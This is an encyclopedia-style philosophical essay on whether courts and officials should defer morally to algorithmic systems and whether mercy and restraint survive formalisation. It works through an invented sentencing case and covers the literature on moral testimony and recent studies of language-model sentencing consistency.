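# Moral deference to algorithms, and whether mercy and restraint survive formalisation

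## Algorithms, discretion and the question of who judges

Algorithmic decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by a fixed computational procedure, or with its output as a main input. Courts, banks and welfare offices use it. Philosophers and lawyers argue about whether a system's accuracy or consistency gives people good reason to defer to it on moral questions. They also argue about whether mercy, practical wisdom and restraint can survive once officials have turned a decision into a written rule, a number or a pattern learned from data.

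Criminal sentencing raises both questions. In an invented case, a court has convicted a 20-year-old, and the sentencing guideline gives 60 months in prison. The defendant has an illness that will make prison unusually hard. The defendant's risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to do something such as reoffend, is high, mostly because of the defendant's age.

### One defendant, four ways of deciding

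A guideline of the American federal type recommends a term based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. (The recommendation is usually a narrow range, but a single figure keeps the arithmetic simple.) The illness counts only if the guideline lists health as a ground for mitigation, and somebody must then decide whether this illness qualifies. Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, doubts that anyone can apply guidelines mechanically, because applying them involves deciding questions such as whether a given factor mitigates, and because they tend to set only a minimum and a maximum, between which the judge must still choose.

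The risk score has different inputs. COMPAS, a well-known American tool, uses the answers to 137 questions, which come from the defendant or the criminal record, to produce a score on a 10-point scale. Judges in many US states consult such tools, and *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) lists age, employment history and prior record among the factors behind the more sophisticated ones. The illness would not affect the score unless the questionnaire included a question about it. Being 20 raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending, but youth usually counts in the defendant's favour when judging blame, since most people hold the young less responsible for what they do. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a high score may therefore be adding time for the defendant's youth, which would otherwise be a reason to shorten it.

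A language model is a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and then train further to follow instructions. The court can give it the charge, the record, the doctor's letter and the guideline itself, and it can respond with a proposed term and written reasons. Unlike the guideline and the score, it does not need a separate field for illness. A current model would very probably mention the illness and might well propose less than 60 months. It is harder to establish why the model arrived at that figure. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) points to the hidden training data and the difficulty of following the processing inside such models. The reasons the model gives may not be what produced the figure, and a differently worded request may produce a different one.

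The judge has all of this information. Discretion is an official's authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, and a judge who has it can adjourn for a medical report, find out what treatment the prison offers, set the score aside because it rests on age, listen to the defendant, or impose 40 months and explain why. The judge can also decide that a factor nobody thought to list matters in this case. But if the legislature has set a mandatory minimum of 60 months for the offence, the judge cannot go below it because of the illness. Defenders of discretion also have to admit a drawback, which is that a judge in the next courtroom may give the same defendant the full 60 months.

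### Formalisation and measurement

To formalise a decision is to restate it so that it depends only on listed inputs and a stated or learned procedure. The sentence *S* becomes a function of those inputs:

*S* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

A factor that isn't on the list affects *S* only through listed inputs that vary with it. Two defendants who match on every listed input get the same sentence. Admirers and critics of formalisation are often responding to this same property, which excludes the judge's bad mood but also an illness that nobody listed.

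Once the illness is listed, *f* still needs a value for it. That could be a tick in a box, a grade from 0 to 3, or a doctor's estimate of how much harder each month will be, and each of these leaves out some of what the doctor knows. Sometimes nobody can measure the thing that matters, so a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, has to be used instead. Developers of risk tools, for example, want to predict offending, but their records contain arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do.

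The procedure can come from two places. A deductive algorithm applies rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might reduce the guideline term by a fifth if a doctor certifies that prison would be exceptionally hard. For the 20-year-old, that gives 60 × 0.8 = 48 months. Anyone can read the rule, check the arithmetic and object to the size of the reduction.

An inductive algorithm is a procedure learned from past cases. A developer gathers the records of people whom courts dealt with earlier, notes which of them the police arrested again, and has a computer find the weights that fit those records best. Suppose the result were this (the numbers are made up, and real tools use many more inputs):

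log-odds of rearrest = −0.5 + 0.3 × (earlier convictions) − 0.05 × (age − 30)

For two people with one earlier conviction each, the formula gives a 20-year-old a score of 0.3, which converts to a probability of about 57 per cent, and a 40-year-old a score of −0.7, or about 33 per cent. The scores differ only because of age. The weight on age came from the data, without anyone writing a rule that youth should count against a defendant. The formula has no term for illness.

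The outcome a system is trained to predict matters a good deal. Risk scores are based on data about later arrests, but a developer could instead train a system on past sentences to predict what judges would have imposed. If judges had habitually reduced terms for illness, such a system might do the same without anyone having written that rule. It would also reproduce their failings. Ryberg argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that this method has serious problems wherever actual sentences differ from what they ought to be, and that greater uniformity between judges is then not necessarily an improvement.

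Dagan and Baron (2023), in *The Compassionate Computer*, use the deductive–inductive distinction to ask what kinds of mercy a computer could deliver. Researchers who try to build moral principles into machines make much the same distinction between top-down and bottom-up systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes one of each. MoralDM, which is top-down, weighs consequences but switches to a mode less sensitive to them when a "sacred value" is at stake. Marcello Guarini's bottom-up system is a neural network trained on moral dilemmas labelled with the accepted answers. It had problems reclassifying cases, and Guarini concedes that learning from cases is not enough by itself. Language models are inductive, but a court can include the written guideline in its prompt, so the two kinds mix in practice.

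How well sentencing suits either kind is disputed. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf (2018) argue in the computer's favour that the court has already established the relevant facts by the time of sentencing, so no one has to judge whether a witness is credible. They concede that programmers may find it difficult to capture what experienced judges know, and that the resulting sentences could be too harsh or too soft. The sick defendant is a problem for their first point, because how hard prison will be for this person is a fact about the future that no trial has established.

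### To inform, to recommend, to decide

An algorithm can have three roles in a decision. It informs when it supplies a fact or an estimate, such as a risk score of 8 out of 10, and leaves the judge to choose the outcome. It recommends when it proposes an outcome, such as a sentence of 66 months, that the judge may reject. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, even if the defendant can appeal afterwards.

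Information, recommendations and decisions are not sharply separate. A risk score is already close to a recommendation, because a higher score is supposed to point to a longer sentence, other things being equal. A recommendation can become a decision with no change in the software. Taylor illustrates this with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs the relevant factors herself. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. ProTRACTOR's outputs are formally only recommendations, but they determine every sentence Joe gives. Taylor grants that few if any real judges behave like Joe. The example is useful because the two judges' sentences are equally good, so anyone who objects to Joe's conduct must object to something other than error.

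### Two independent questions

Joe's habit is a case of moral deference, which means holding a moral belief, or acting on it, because someone or something else says so rather than because one sees the reasons. Philosophers disagree about when this is acceptable. The first question is whether people should defer in this way to a system because it decides more accurately or consistently than they do.

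The second question concerns mercy, practical wisdom and restraint, which formal procedures may exclude. Mercy is treating someone less harshly than is permitted, out of concern for that person. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. Restraint is choosing not to use a power one has and may be entitled to use.

People might have excellent reason to defer to a system with a superb record of working out what offenders deserve, but that record would not show that the system can be merciful. If the 20-year-old deserves 60 months, its output is 60, and the calculation has no step at which someone could accept that figure and still want to let this defendant out sooner. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of a talk, machines may help to make outcomes more consistent or more just, but mercy,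 which is undeserved by definition, will be far harder to automate. *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless* (Menashe, 2021) likewise treats mercy in sentencing as separate from justice, retribution and the tailoring of a sentence to the individual.

The reverse is also possible. A crude sentencing chart could be full of mistakes but end with a line permitting the judge to reduce any term out of compassion. Judges using it could be as merciful as they liked, even though nobody should trust its figures.

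One view of mercy does connect the questions. If leniency towards the sick defendant is part of getting the sentence right, then a system that does not account for the illness is inaccurate and has not earned deference. Whether all mercy is like this is one of the main disagreements among theories of mercy.

### From "Let us calculate" to Weizenbaum

The hope of settling moral disputes by procedure is older than the computer. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, planned a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs in which simple signs would stand for simple ideas and combinations of signs for complex ones. The rules for manipulating the signs would mirror the rules of valid reasoning, so a fallacy would show up as a slip in calculation. Leibniz regarded arithmetic and algebra as working samples of the scheme. Couturat's *The Logic of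 Leibniz* (2012), translated from a French study of 1901, quotes a letter of 1677 in which Leibniz expects the signs to let people reason in ethics more or less as they do in geometry. Two philosophers who disagreed would say "Let us calculate!" and take up their pens, with a friend present if they liked.

Couturat raises the worry that reasoning here gives way to a blind mechanism. Leibniz accepted the description but denied that it was a defect. Every long deduction works that way, because a mathematician who stopped to recall the meaning of each sign would never reach the end. This is a fair defence of trusting the steps, but a weaker one of trusting the premises. Leibniz hoped that breaking concepts down into their simplest parts would settle many of the premises too. But as Couturat explains, a deduction is still relative to its premises, and in the case of the 20-year-old, the dispute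 is about whether illness should shorten a sentence at all.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, started from the premise that pleasure and pain are what count, and he proposed a way to measure them. Chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven dimensions of their value: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not) and extent (the number of people affected). To assess an act, one adds up each affected person's pleasures and pains, including later ones, subtracts the pains from the pleasures, and sums the results over everybody. For the 60-month sentence, the illness would make the defendant's pain more intense, and the people whom a longer term might protect would count under extent.

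Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out this procedure before every moral judgement or judicial act, but he thought people should keep it in view, and that their deliberation would be more exact the closer it came to the full procedure. In the same chapter he concedes that when people value a landed estate, they consider how long and how surely they will hold it, but never the intensity of the pleasure it will bring, because that depends on what a particular owner will do with it. How much worse prison would be for the sick defendant than for others is similarly hard to measure.

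By the 1970s machines could do the adding, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected sharply. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' own words back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people confided in it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes judgement from calculation. It argues that a computer's decision is a logical process that can have only one outcome, and that "judgment" is the wrong word for it. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book contrasts deciding, which a programmer can ultimately reduce to computation, with choosing, which draws on judgement and therefore on non-mathematical things like emotion. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces part of the idea to a passage by the political theorist Hannah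 Arendt, which Weizenbaum quotes, about policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated".

The single-outcome test is weaker than it looks. A language model can return different prison sentences for the same case file, because its software usually picks among likely words partly at random, and no one would say that this randomness turns calculation into judgement. A judge who would always give this defendant 48 months is still judging. Weizenbaum's stronger argument concerns the grounds of a decision. He allows that computers may sometimes reach correct judicial decisions, but on grounds that no human being should accept, and he concludes that some tasks call for a wisdom machines do not have.

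John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two traded replies in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denied having set any limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He objected that a computer learns about the world in a way no human does, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. McCarthy replied in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that people who are both deaf and blind also learn about the world in an unusual way, yet end up with much the same view of it as others. He added that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions and not in rationality.

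In the case of the 20-year-old, McCarthy's advice would be to correct the formula by including the illness and reconsidering the weight on age. For Weizenbaum no correction would be enough, because the decision would still be made by a formula. A year later, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, proposed using the computer to test the law itself. If a program could do the judge's work, that would bear on whether law ever dictates a result or whether judges merely present their own inclinations as law.

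In his response to McCarthy, Weizenbaum also complained, almost in passing, that people constantly ask experts what they should do, and said that they do not need "expert" guidance on moral questions. This broader claim would rule out deferring to a wise friend or a priest as firmly as it rules out deferring to a machine.

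## When it is wrong to take another's word on a moral question

Most later philosophers have not rejected moral guidance as broadly as Weizenbaum did. Many accept that a person may sometimes take another's word on a moral question, but still think there is something wrong with doing so that isn't wrong with taking another's word about geography.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment. He gets around New York with Google Maps and sees no harm in depending on it. He imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions just as quickly. A user who wonders whether the taste of a steak can outweigh an animal's suffering just types in the question. Howell asks why relying on this app still seems worse than relying on the map, even if the app is always right and its users know this.

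Suppose the judge who has to sentence the sick 20-year-old also asks the app how long the term should be, reads "48 months" and imposes it without knowing why the answer isn't 60. The app is always right, so any fault must lie in something other than the answer, as it did with Judge Joe and his sentencing program.

### What counts as deference

Howell defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of some other act of believing the same thing. (Read strictly, this would exclude an app that believes nothing, but he clearly means to include it.) If the judge reads the app's answer, thinks about what prison would do to this defendant and comes to see why 48 months is right, the judge isn't deferring, because the app prompted the belief but no longer sustains it. People can also defer to their earlier selves, which Howell finds just as odd as deferring to someone else. For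 example, someone with amnesia might learn that they used to think abortion wrong and readopt the view for that reason alone.

People can also defer in action without deferring in belief. A man with a shaky sense of style may wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks good. Judge Joe might likewise impose his program's figure without having an opinion about it, or he might come to believe that the offender deserves it. Howell's paper is mainly about belief, but the offender serves the same term whether or not the judge believes it is deserved.

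Howell then sorts moral deference by what the adviser contributes. The larger the contribution, the more troubling he finds the deference. In *empirical* deference, the adviser's advantage is knowing the facts. If a prison doctor tells the judge that 60 months would be too harsh, and the doctor's only advantage is knowing how the illness progresses in a cell, the judge is really relying on the doctor's medical knowledge, which seems unproblematic.

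In *derivative* deference, the adviser applies values that the person already has. Howell's example is a believer who thinks that lying is wrong and that parents deserve honour, and who asks a priest how to answer parents who want to know if they were good parents. The priest works as a sort of moral calculator. Similarly, a judge who already thinks that illness should shorten a sentence and that a grave offence should lengthen it might ask a system to weigh the two. This is more worrying if the judge can't tell which values produced the answer, as could easily happen with a system trained on the judge's own past sentences.

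*Foundational* deference goes furthest, because the person adopts a value they did not have before. For example, a judge with no view on whether a prisoner's suffering matters asks the app, reads that it matters, and believes so from then on.

In practice, empirical and moral questions can be hard to tell apart. A judge who adds months to a sentence because a risk score is high has accepted an empirical prediction and also, perhaps without noticing, the moral view that predicted reoffending should count towards punishment.

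### McGrath's argument against moral realism

The philosopher Sarah McGrath used the puzzle against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks about them. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out her argument like this:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts, people better placed than others to discover the moral facts.
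2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

McGrath limits the third premise to "pure" cases, in which the adviser neither knows more about the non-moral facts nor is more clear-headed than the person asking. There is nothing suspicious about asking a friend in the non-profit sector which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or about a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student asking a colleague to suggest a grade. It is suspicious if a man slaps a colleague for misreading his question at a colloquium and his only defence is that somebody told him it was morally permissible.

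Giving up realism may not help much. As Davia and Palmira point out, the puzzle arises for any view on which a moral question has the same answer whoever asks it, and some opponents of realism hold such views. Christine Korsgaard, for instance, derives moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent, so they bind every agent. Realists can also reject the second premise by finding a fault in deference that does not depend on whether moral facts exist. Most explanations that philosophers have proposed identify a fault of this kind.

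### What might be wrong with it

The simplest explanation for why moral deference is wrong is that nobody can check the adviser. A traveller can test a map by seeing whether it leads to the restaurant. McGrath argued that to test a moral adviser, people would have to compare the adviser's answers with the moral facts, which they can reach only through their own moral reasoning. If a person shouldn't defer without such a test, then either they cannot establish that the adviser is reliable or they can answer the question themselves.

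Sliwa replies in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) that this argument proves too much. People have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, so the argument gives them no reason to prefer it to a friend's. Everybody accepts reports of what others saw, even though nobody can test another person's eyesight without relying on somebody's senses. A track record is also easier to establish than McGrath's argument suggests. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, retells David Enoch's example in which emotion easily sways Enoch's views about military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first, and Enoch has later come to agree with the colleague. His own later judgements therefore give him good evidence that the colleague is the better judge of war. Doubts about reliability are a good reason to distrust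 many actual advisers, and whether any existing machine has earned such trust is a separate question. But these doubts cannot explain the unease about Google Morals, whose users know it is reliable.

Alison Hills has the best-known explanation, which is that deference leaves out moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats this grasp as a set of six abilities. Suppose the moral claim is that the defendant's sentence should be shorter, and the reason is that the illness makes each month in prison harder. A judge who understands this can:

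- follow someone else's explanation of it;
- explain it in the judge's own words;
- get from the reason to the conclusion;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a frail 80-year-old;
- supply the reason when given the conclusion;
- supply the right reason in the similar case too.

She argues that morally worthy action is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that acting for those reasons takes understanding. Being told that something is right does not normally provide understanding, because understanding involves abilities, which come from practice. She concludes that a person who acts on another's word may do the right thing, but the act is not morally worthy. The same is true of Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change out of self-interest, although the deferring person's motives may be good.

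The conclusion is weaker than it may look. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that being told something gives people knowledge at best, but argues that there is no reason to think they would understand more if they disregarded a reliable adviser. The judge who knows that 48 months is right can still ask why, and knowing the answer may help in working out the reasons. Sliwa adds that an adviser can pass on reasons along with verdicts, as a physics textbook does. A later article, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from living through a situation.

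Howell makes a different objection using invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing pain unnecessarily is bad, learns that it is, and can justify and explain anything from such answers. Ursula reliably does and feels the right thing but is poor at giving reasons. Urkel does well by Hills's list and Ursula does badly, yet Ursula seems more admirable.

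Howell thinks Urkel lacks virtue. A generous person believes in giving, is moved to give and feels no selfish regret afterwards, and each of these supports the others. Howell argues that virtue requires this kind of integration, and that a belief taken on another's word comes without the feelings and motives that belong with it. Someone can accept an expert's view that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still be bored by it. Similarly, a judge can accept that the illness matters and still feel nothing about how prison will affect this defendant. Having to ask may also reveal an earlier fault, because a person who needs an app to learn that suffering is bad presumably wasn't troubled by it before. Howell concludes that the person who defers is worse off in character than one who reached the same belief unaided. He does not conclude that the act was wrong, and he accepts that people should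 often defer.

Hills grants that full virtue needs integration but doubts that deference is the obstacle. Somebody who "just sees" that helping the needy is right may not care much about it either. A belief that came from a trustworthy adviser may fit well with everything else the person thinks, and could be a first step towards virtue. Howell can agree, because on his definition a belief that has become part of someone's character in this way no longer rests on deference. The remaining dispute is about beliefs that continue to rest on someone's word.

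Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, criticises the earlier explanations and proposes one based on authenticity. Roughly, a person's moral beliefs, unlike their beliefs about geography, ought to express their true self. A belief that rests on someone else's word does not, so it falls short of an ideal. Fritz thinks this only raises the further questions of whether people have a true self and whether expressing it matters so much, and notes that Mogensen has doubts about both. The ideal is also odd to apply to a court, since it's hard to see why the 20-year-old should care whether a 48-month sentence expresses the judge's true self. Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-written lives*, keeps the worry about autonomy but drops the true self. On this view, some kinds of deference are bad because they put one person under another's rule. This objection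 applies more clearly to a domineering priest than to an app, unless somebody controls the app's answers.

Davia and Palmira argue that pure moral deference is irrational for a reason that isn't specific to morality. They borrow the notion of an epistemic peer, someone who knows the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and is equally intelligent, thoughtful and free of bias. They argue that the adviser in McGrath's pure cases is only a peer, having no advantage in facts or clear-headedness. On any subject, it is irrational to abandon one's own reasoning entirely for a peer's. Philosophers disagree about how far a person should move when a peer disagrees, with some recommending no change and others a compromise or suspended judgement, but none of these positions involves simply adopting the peer's view.

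This is a good answer to McGrath, because it blocks the comparison between moral and geographical experts. It is less effective for the cases of Google Morals, which is nobody's peer, and Enoch's colleague, whose better record Enoch has observed over time. Davia and Palmira do not deny that moral experts may exist, or that people might sometimes defer to them without suspicion. Howell's puzzle is that the suspicion seems to remain even then.

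### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks philosophers' examples have misled people. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his new suit by saving a drowning child. Most people who take someone's word on a moral question are in a more ordinary position. An engaged couple ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist leaving for a dangerous region asks a friend whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying.

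These people have good reasons to rely on a friend. The couple's own interests may be distorting their view of what is fair, and thinking harder may only produce better excuses. The friend may also be more skilled at moral judgement. Sliwa compares moral perception to reading X-rays, where a doctor needs to have seen many pictures to tell an artefact from a sign of disease. A judge who recently lost a relative to the same illness the defendant has would have reason to consult a colleague because the loss may distort her view. A newly appointed judge would have reason to do so because the colleague may be more skilled.

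On this view, something other than deference is at fault in the troubling cases. The man with the suit is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another stock example, Eleanor stops thinking about whether it is wrong to eat meat and adopts a friend's opinion. This is a mistake because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so a generally sensible friend is not a reliable guide to that question, just as one art expert cannot settle a dispute about whether a painting is a real Monet. Other people ask for advice so that they will have someone to blame. Each of these faults also occurs in non-moral cases. For example, a laboratory worker might let a partner interpret all the data and then blame the partner for mistakes.

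Together these diagnoses cover many cases, since deferring on an easy moral question exposes ignorance and hard questions tend to be controversial. But they leave open the case of a judge of good will who faces a hard question about illness and punishment, knows that the app is right about it, and adopts its answer without seeing why. Howell thinks something is still missing. Sliwa would say that the judge has done as well as a limited person can, and that worrying about the moral worth of the sentence is like worrying whether a weak swimmer gets full credit for calling someone else to save a drowning child.

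Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deference can be a duty. In his summary, titled *Moral Deference*, he reasons that people must, other things being equal, minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that deferring to a better judge is sometimes the way to do so. He concludes that deferring is sometimes morally required and may even be admirable.

Suppose the judge is right 80 per cent of the time and an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. Over 100 defendants, the judge would wrong 20 by deciding alone and 10 by always deferring, so deferring halves each defendant's chance of being wronged. Suppose also that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the two make their mistakes independently. They are then both right in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, where the adviser is right in 18 and the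 judge in 8. A judge who insists on following their own view in these 26 cases wrongs 18 people to spare 8. If the judge does this to develop their own moral understanding, the defendants bear the risk for the judge's benefit.

The phrase "other things being equal" matters here because some mistakes are worse than others. If the judge's 20 mistakes each add 6 months to a sentence and the adviser's 10 each add 36, deferring triples the total excess, from 120 months to 360. Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose 5 of the 100 defendants have illnesses that the adviser never takes into account, and it gets all 5 wrong, along with 5 of the other 95. The judge gets 1 of the 5 wrong and 19 of the 95. A judge who always defers would wrong 10 people, but one who defers about the 95 and judges the sick defendants independently would wrong only 6. By Enoch's principle, a judge who knew this should not defer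 about the 20-year-old.

Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, but he tries to explain it without making it a reason to refuse to defer. He distinguishes caring about doing whatever turns out to be right from caring about the particular things that make acts right, such as this defendant's suffering. People want moral judgement to come with the second kind of concern, and someone who asks an app shows only the first. He thinks people feel the same unease about any evidence that an act is wrong if that evidence gives no hint of why.

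Skarsaune (2016), in *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction*, accepts that neither autonomy nor understanding can justify running a higher risk of wronging others, but makes an exception because some actions communicate a person's own judgement, which is how people get to know one another. If we would want others to act on their own judgement towards us, even at some extra risk of wronging us, we should act on ours towards them. A friend deciding whether to forgive a betrayal might be such a case. The exception would rarely cover criminal sentencing, since few defendants would accept double the risk of an unjust sentence to get to know the judge.

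In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) doubts that moral deference needs excusing. He imagines that a poor cousin from the country is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. Sreenivasan's flat is tiny, and he doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. His friend Gina, who is reliably right about generosity, tells him that it doesn't, and he believes her without seeing why.

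He agrees that it would be better to understand, but suppose he has tried and can't. He can then defer, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him understanding. So the value of understanding gives him no reason, not even an outweighed one, to choose one over another. If he could work out the answer, and doing so would be his best option, he is at fault for not doing it. But he would be equally at fault if he guessed, so the fault does not lie in deferring to Gina.

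The argument is persuasive about a single decision. Over time, though, a person's understanding depends partly on how they dealt with earlier questions, and someone who always consults Gina may never learn to judge what generosity requires. Sreenivasan also points out that Gina, though reliable about generosity, may be no guide to what is right all things considered, which also involves other virtues and conflicts between them. Similarly, an adviser of any kind could be very good at spotting unequal treatment of similar offenders but poor at deciding what sentence one of them should get.

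### Required, and still regrettable

In 2009 Hills wrote that people have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts", while allowing for exceptions. Enoch's argument, by contrast, seems to require deference whenever it would improve accuracy. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds both extremes implausible and proposes a standing presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can override. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, likewise reads the case against deference as a claim that it is bad in one respect, which leaves open whether it is bad overall. Hills now takes a similar position, saying that relying on another's word is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

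The best evidence for the intermediate view is that forming a moral belief on another's word is often harmless, but sustaining it that way is worse. If someone tells me how far arctic foxes range, I can go on believing it for 20 years on that person's word alone. But Knutzen finds it disappointing if someone tells me that hunting them to extinction is wrong and 20 years later I still have no other reason for thinking so. The difference between forming and sustaining a belief also explains why the defenders' examples are so convincing, since most involve a single urgent decision that the person can think about later. The demand to think again has limits, because reflection can take time from other morally important things, and not everyone has the capacity for it.

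### Private persons and officials

Enoch's argument applies more strongly to officials than to most private people. Somebody who asks a friend whether to eat meat is choosing their own conduct, though animals bear some of the consequences. A judge's mistakes harm many other people. At the rates above, a judge who sentences 1,000 offenders over a career would wrong 200 of them by deciding alone and 100 by deferring. Sliwa's worries about bias apply just as strongly, and so does her warning about people who consult an adviser to have someone to blame.

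Officials can sometimes also check an adviser better, because a court can keep records that a private person rarely has. But a record of how often appeal judges agreed with a system measures only that agreement, not whether the system was right. If the adviser is no better than the judge, Davia and Palmira's argument applies, and the judge has no reason to give up their own view entirely.

A private person who defers without understanding loses some moral worth and perhaps some growth. A defendant has little reason to mind if the judge's act lacks moral worth. But two of the abilities on Hills's list matter to defendants, because a judge who lacks them cannot explain the sentence in their own words or deal sensibly with the next case that differs slightly. Sreenivasan's point that understanding may be unavailable is also weaker for a court, which can often adjourn or hear further argument.

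Howell rejects the idea that moral deference is wrong in general because people who defer aren't doing their job. The idea fits a surgeon, who may operate flawlessly from a textbook and still not be much of a surgeon, but private people never took on the job of moral thinker. Howell imagines Gary, who distrusts his own judgement, consults Google Morals about everything and says that if working out morality is his job, he quits. A judge who took on the job of judging cannot give it up in this way and remain a judge. This reply depends on how the job is defined, since a legislature could redefine it as looking up the correct sentence. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, argues that whether it is legitimate to take another's word is as much a moral or political question as one about knowledge, which seems plainly right for officials.

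Authenticity gives an official little reason to refuse advice, because a judge speaks for the court. Howell's concern with character applies better to officials, since a judge who has stopped responding to suffering may not notice when a case calls for a question nobody has thought to ask the adviser. On the intermediate view, a new judge with a full caseload and a reliable adviser may be obliged to follow the adviser today, but should be able to explain, some years later, why illness is a reason for a shorter sentence.

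## The argument that a system calculates better

A judge can only be obliged to follow a reliable adviser if one exists. Supporters of algorithmic decision-making think that machines increasingly qualify, and their argument has three steps:

1. The system judges more accurately and consistently than people do.
2. People should rely on whatever judges more accurately.
3. So people should defer to the system about what to do.

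The argument works only if "accurately" means the same thing throughout. A tool can forecast rearrest accurately, but the argument's conclusion is about what a court should do with the defendant. Supporters have offered evidence of both predictive and moral accuracy, but the evidence of predictive accuracy is much stronger.

### Why formulas often beat people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as reoffending with those of simple formulas that use the same information. The formulas have usually done at least as well, partly because a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time. A person who treats an earlier conviction as very important on Monday and as minor on Friday adds error unrelated to the defendant, even if the weight they give it is right on average.

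This kind of scatter is known as noise, while bias is error that leans one way. Removing noise can make up for a good deal of bias. Suppose the correct sentence for some offence is 48 months, and half the judges in a district give 36 while the other half give 60. The judges are exactly right on average, but every defendant gets a sentence that is 12 months off. A formula that always gives 54 months is too harsh every time, yet every sentence is only 6 months off. (Defendants who would have come before a 36-month judge may not see this as progress.)

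Language models also vary less than people. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, and found far less variability among the models. They consider consistency generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used data from real criminal cases. The models' sentences agreed closely across repeated runs and between models, and correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed.

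These studies measure whether a model gives similar answers when it sees the same case again. Models are less consistent when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's moral choices.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six sets of moral violations, from more to less severe. Each model was asked which of two violations was worse, and then asked again with the order reversed. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed how the model ranked the moral principles, or whether its choices formed a ranking at all. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the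 second least bad in the reversed order. The models answered without reasoning first, which might have changed the results, and people's moral choices also shift with order and framing. Even so, this sensitivity to order would be a serious concern for a judge who wants consistent advice.

### The judges' average as the right answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with 123 retired judges, who passed sentence in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude, using prompts that had no examples, had a few examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

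To measure accuracy, the researchers needed a correct sentence to compare against, and they acknowledged that nobody knows what it is. They used the judges' average instead, which they called a conservative benchmark. All the models deviated less from this average than the judges did. The researchers argued that a model that does better even by this minimal standard is closer to any plausible correct answer, and concluded that models can sentence more accurately than judges when properly prompted.

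This reasoning is partly right. A model that always gave exactly the judges' average would be at least as close to the correct sentence as the judges typically are, whatever the correct sentence is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a model that is only near the average may be further from the correct sentence than the judges typically are. Using the average as the benchmark also means counting mercy as an error.

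Suppose ten judges sentence the same sick defendant. Nine give six years, and one gives two years out of mercy, so the average is (9 × 6 + 2) ÷ 10 = 5.6 years. If error is measured as distance from that average, each of the nine is off by 0.4 years and the merciful judge is off by 3.6 years, nine times as much. A model that always gives six years is also off by 0.4 years, which is less than the judges' mean error of 0.72 years.

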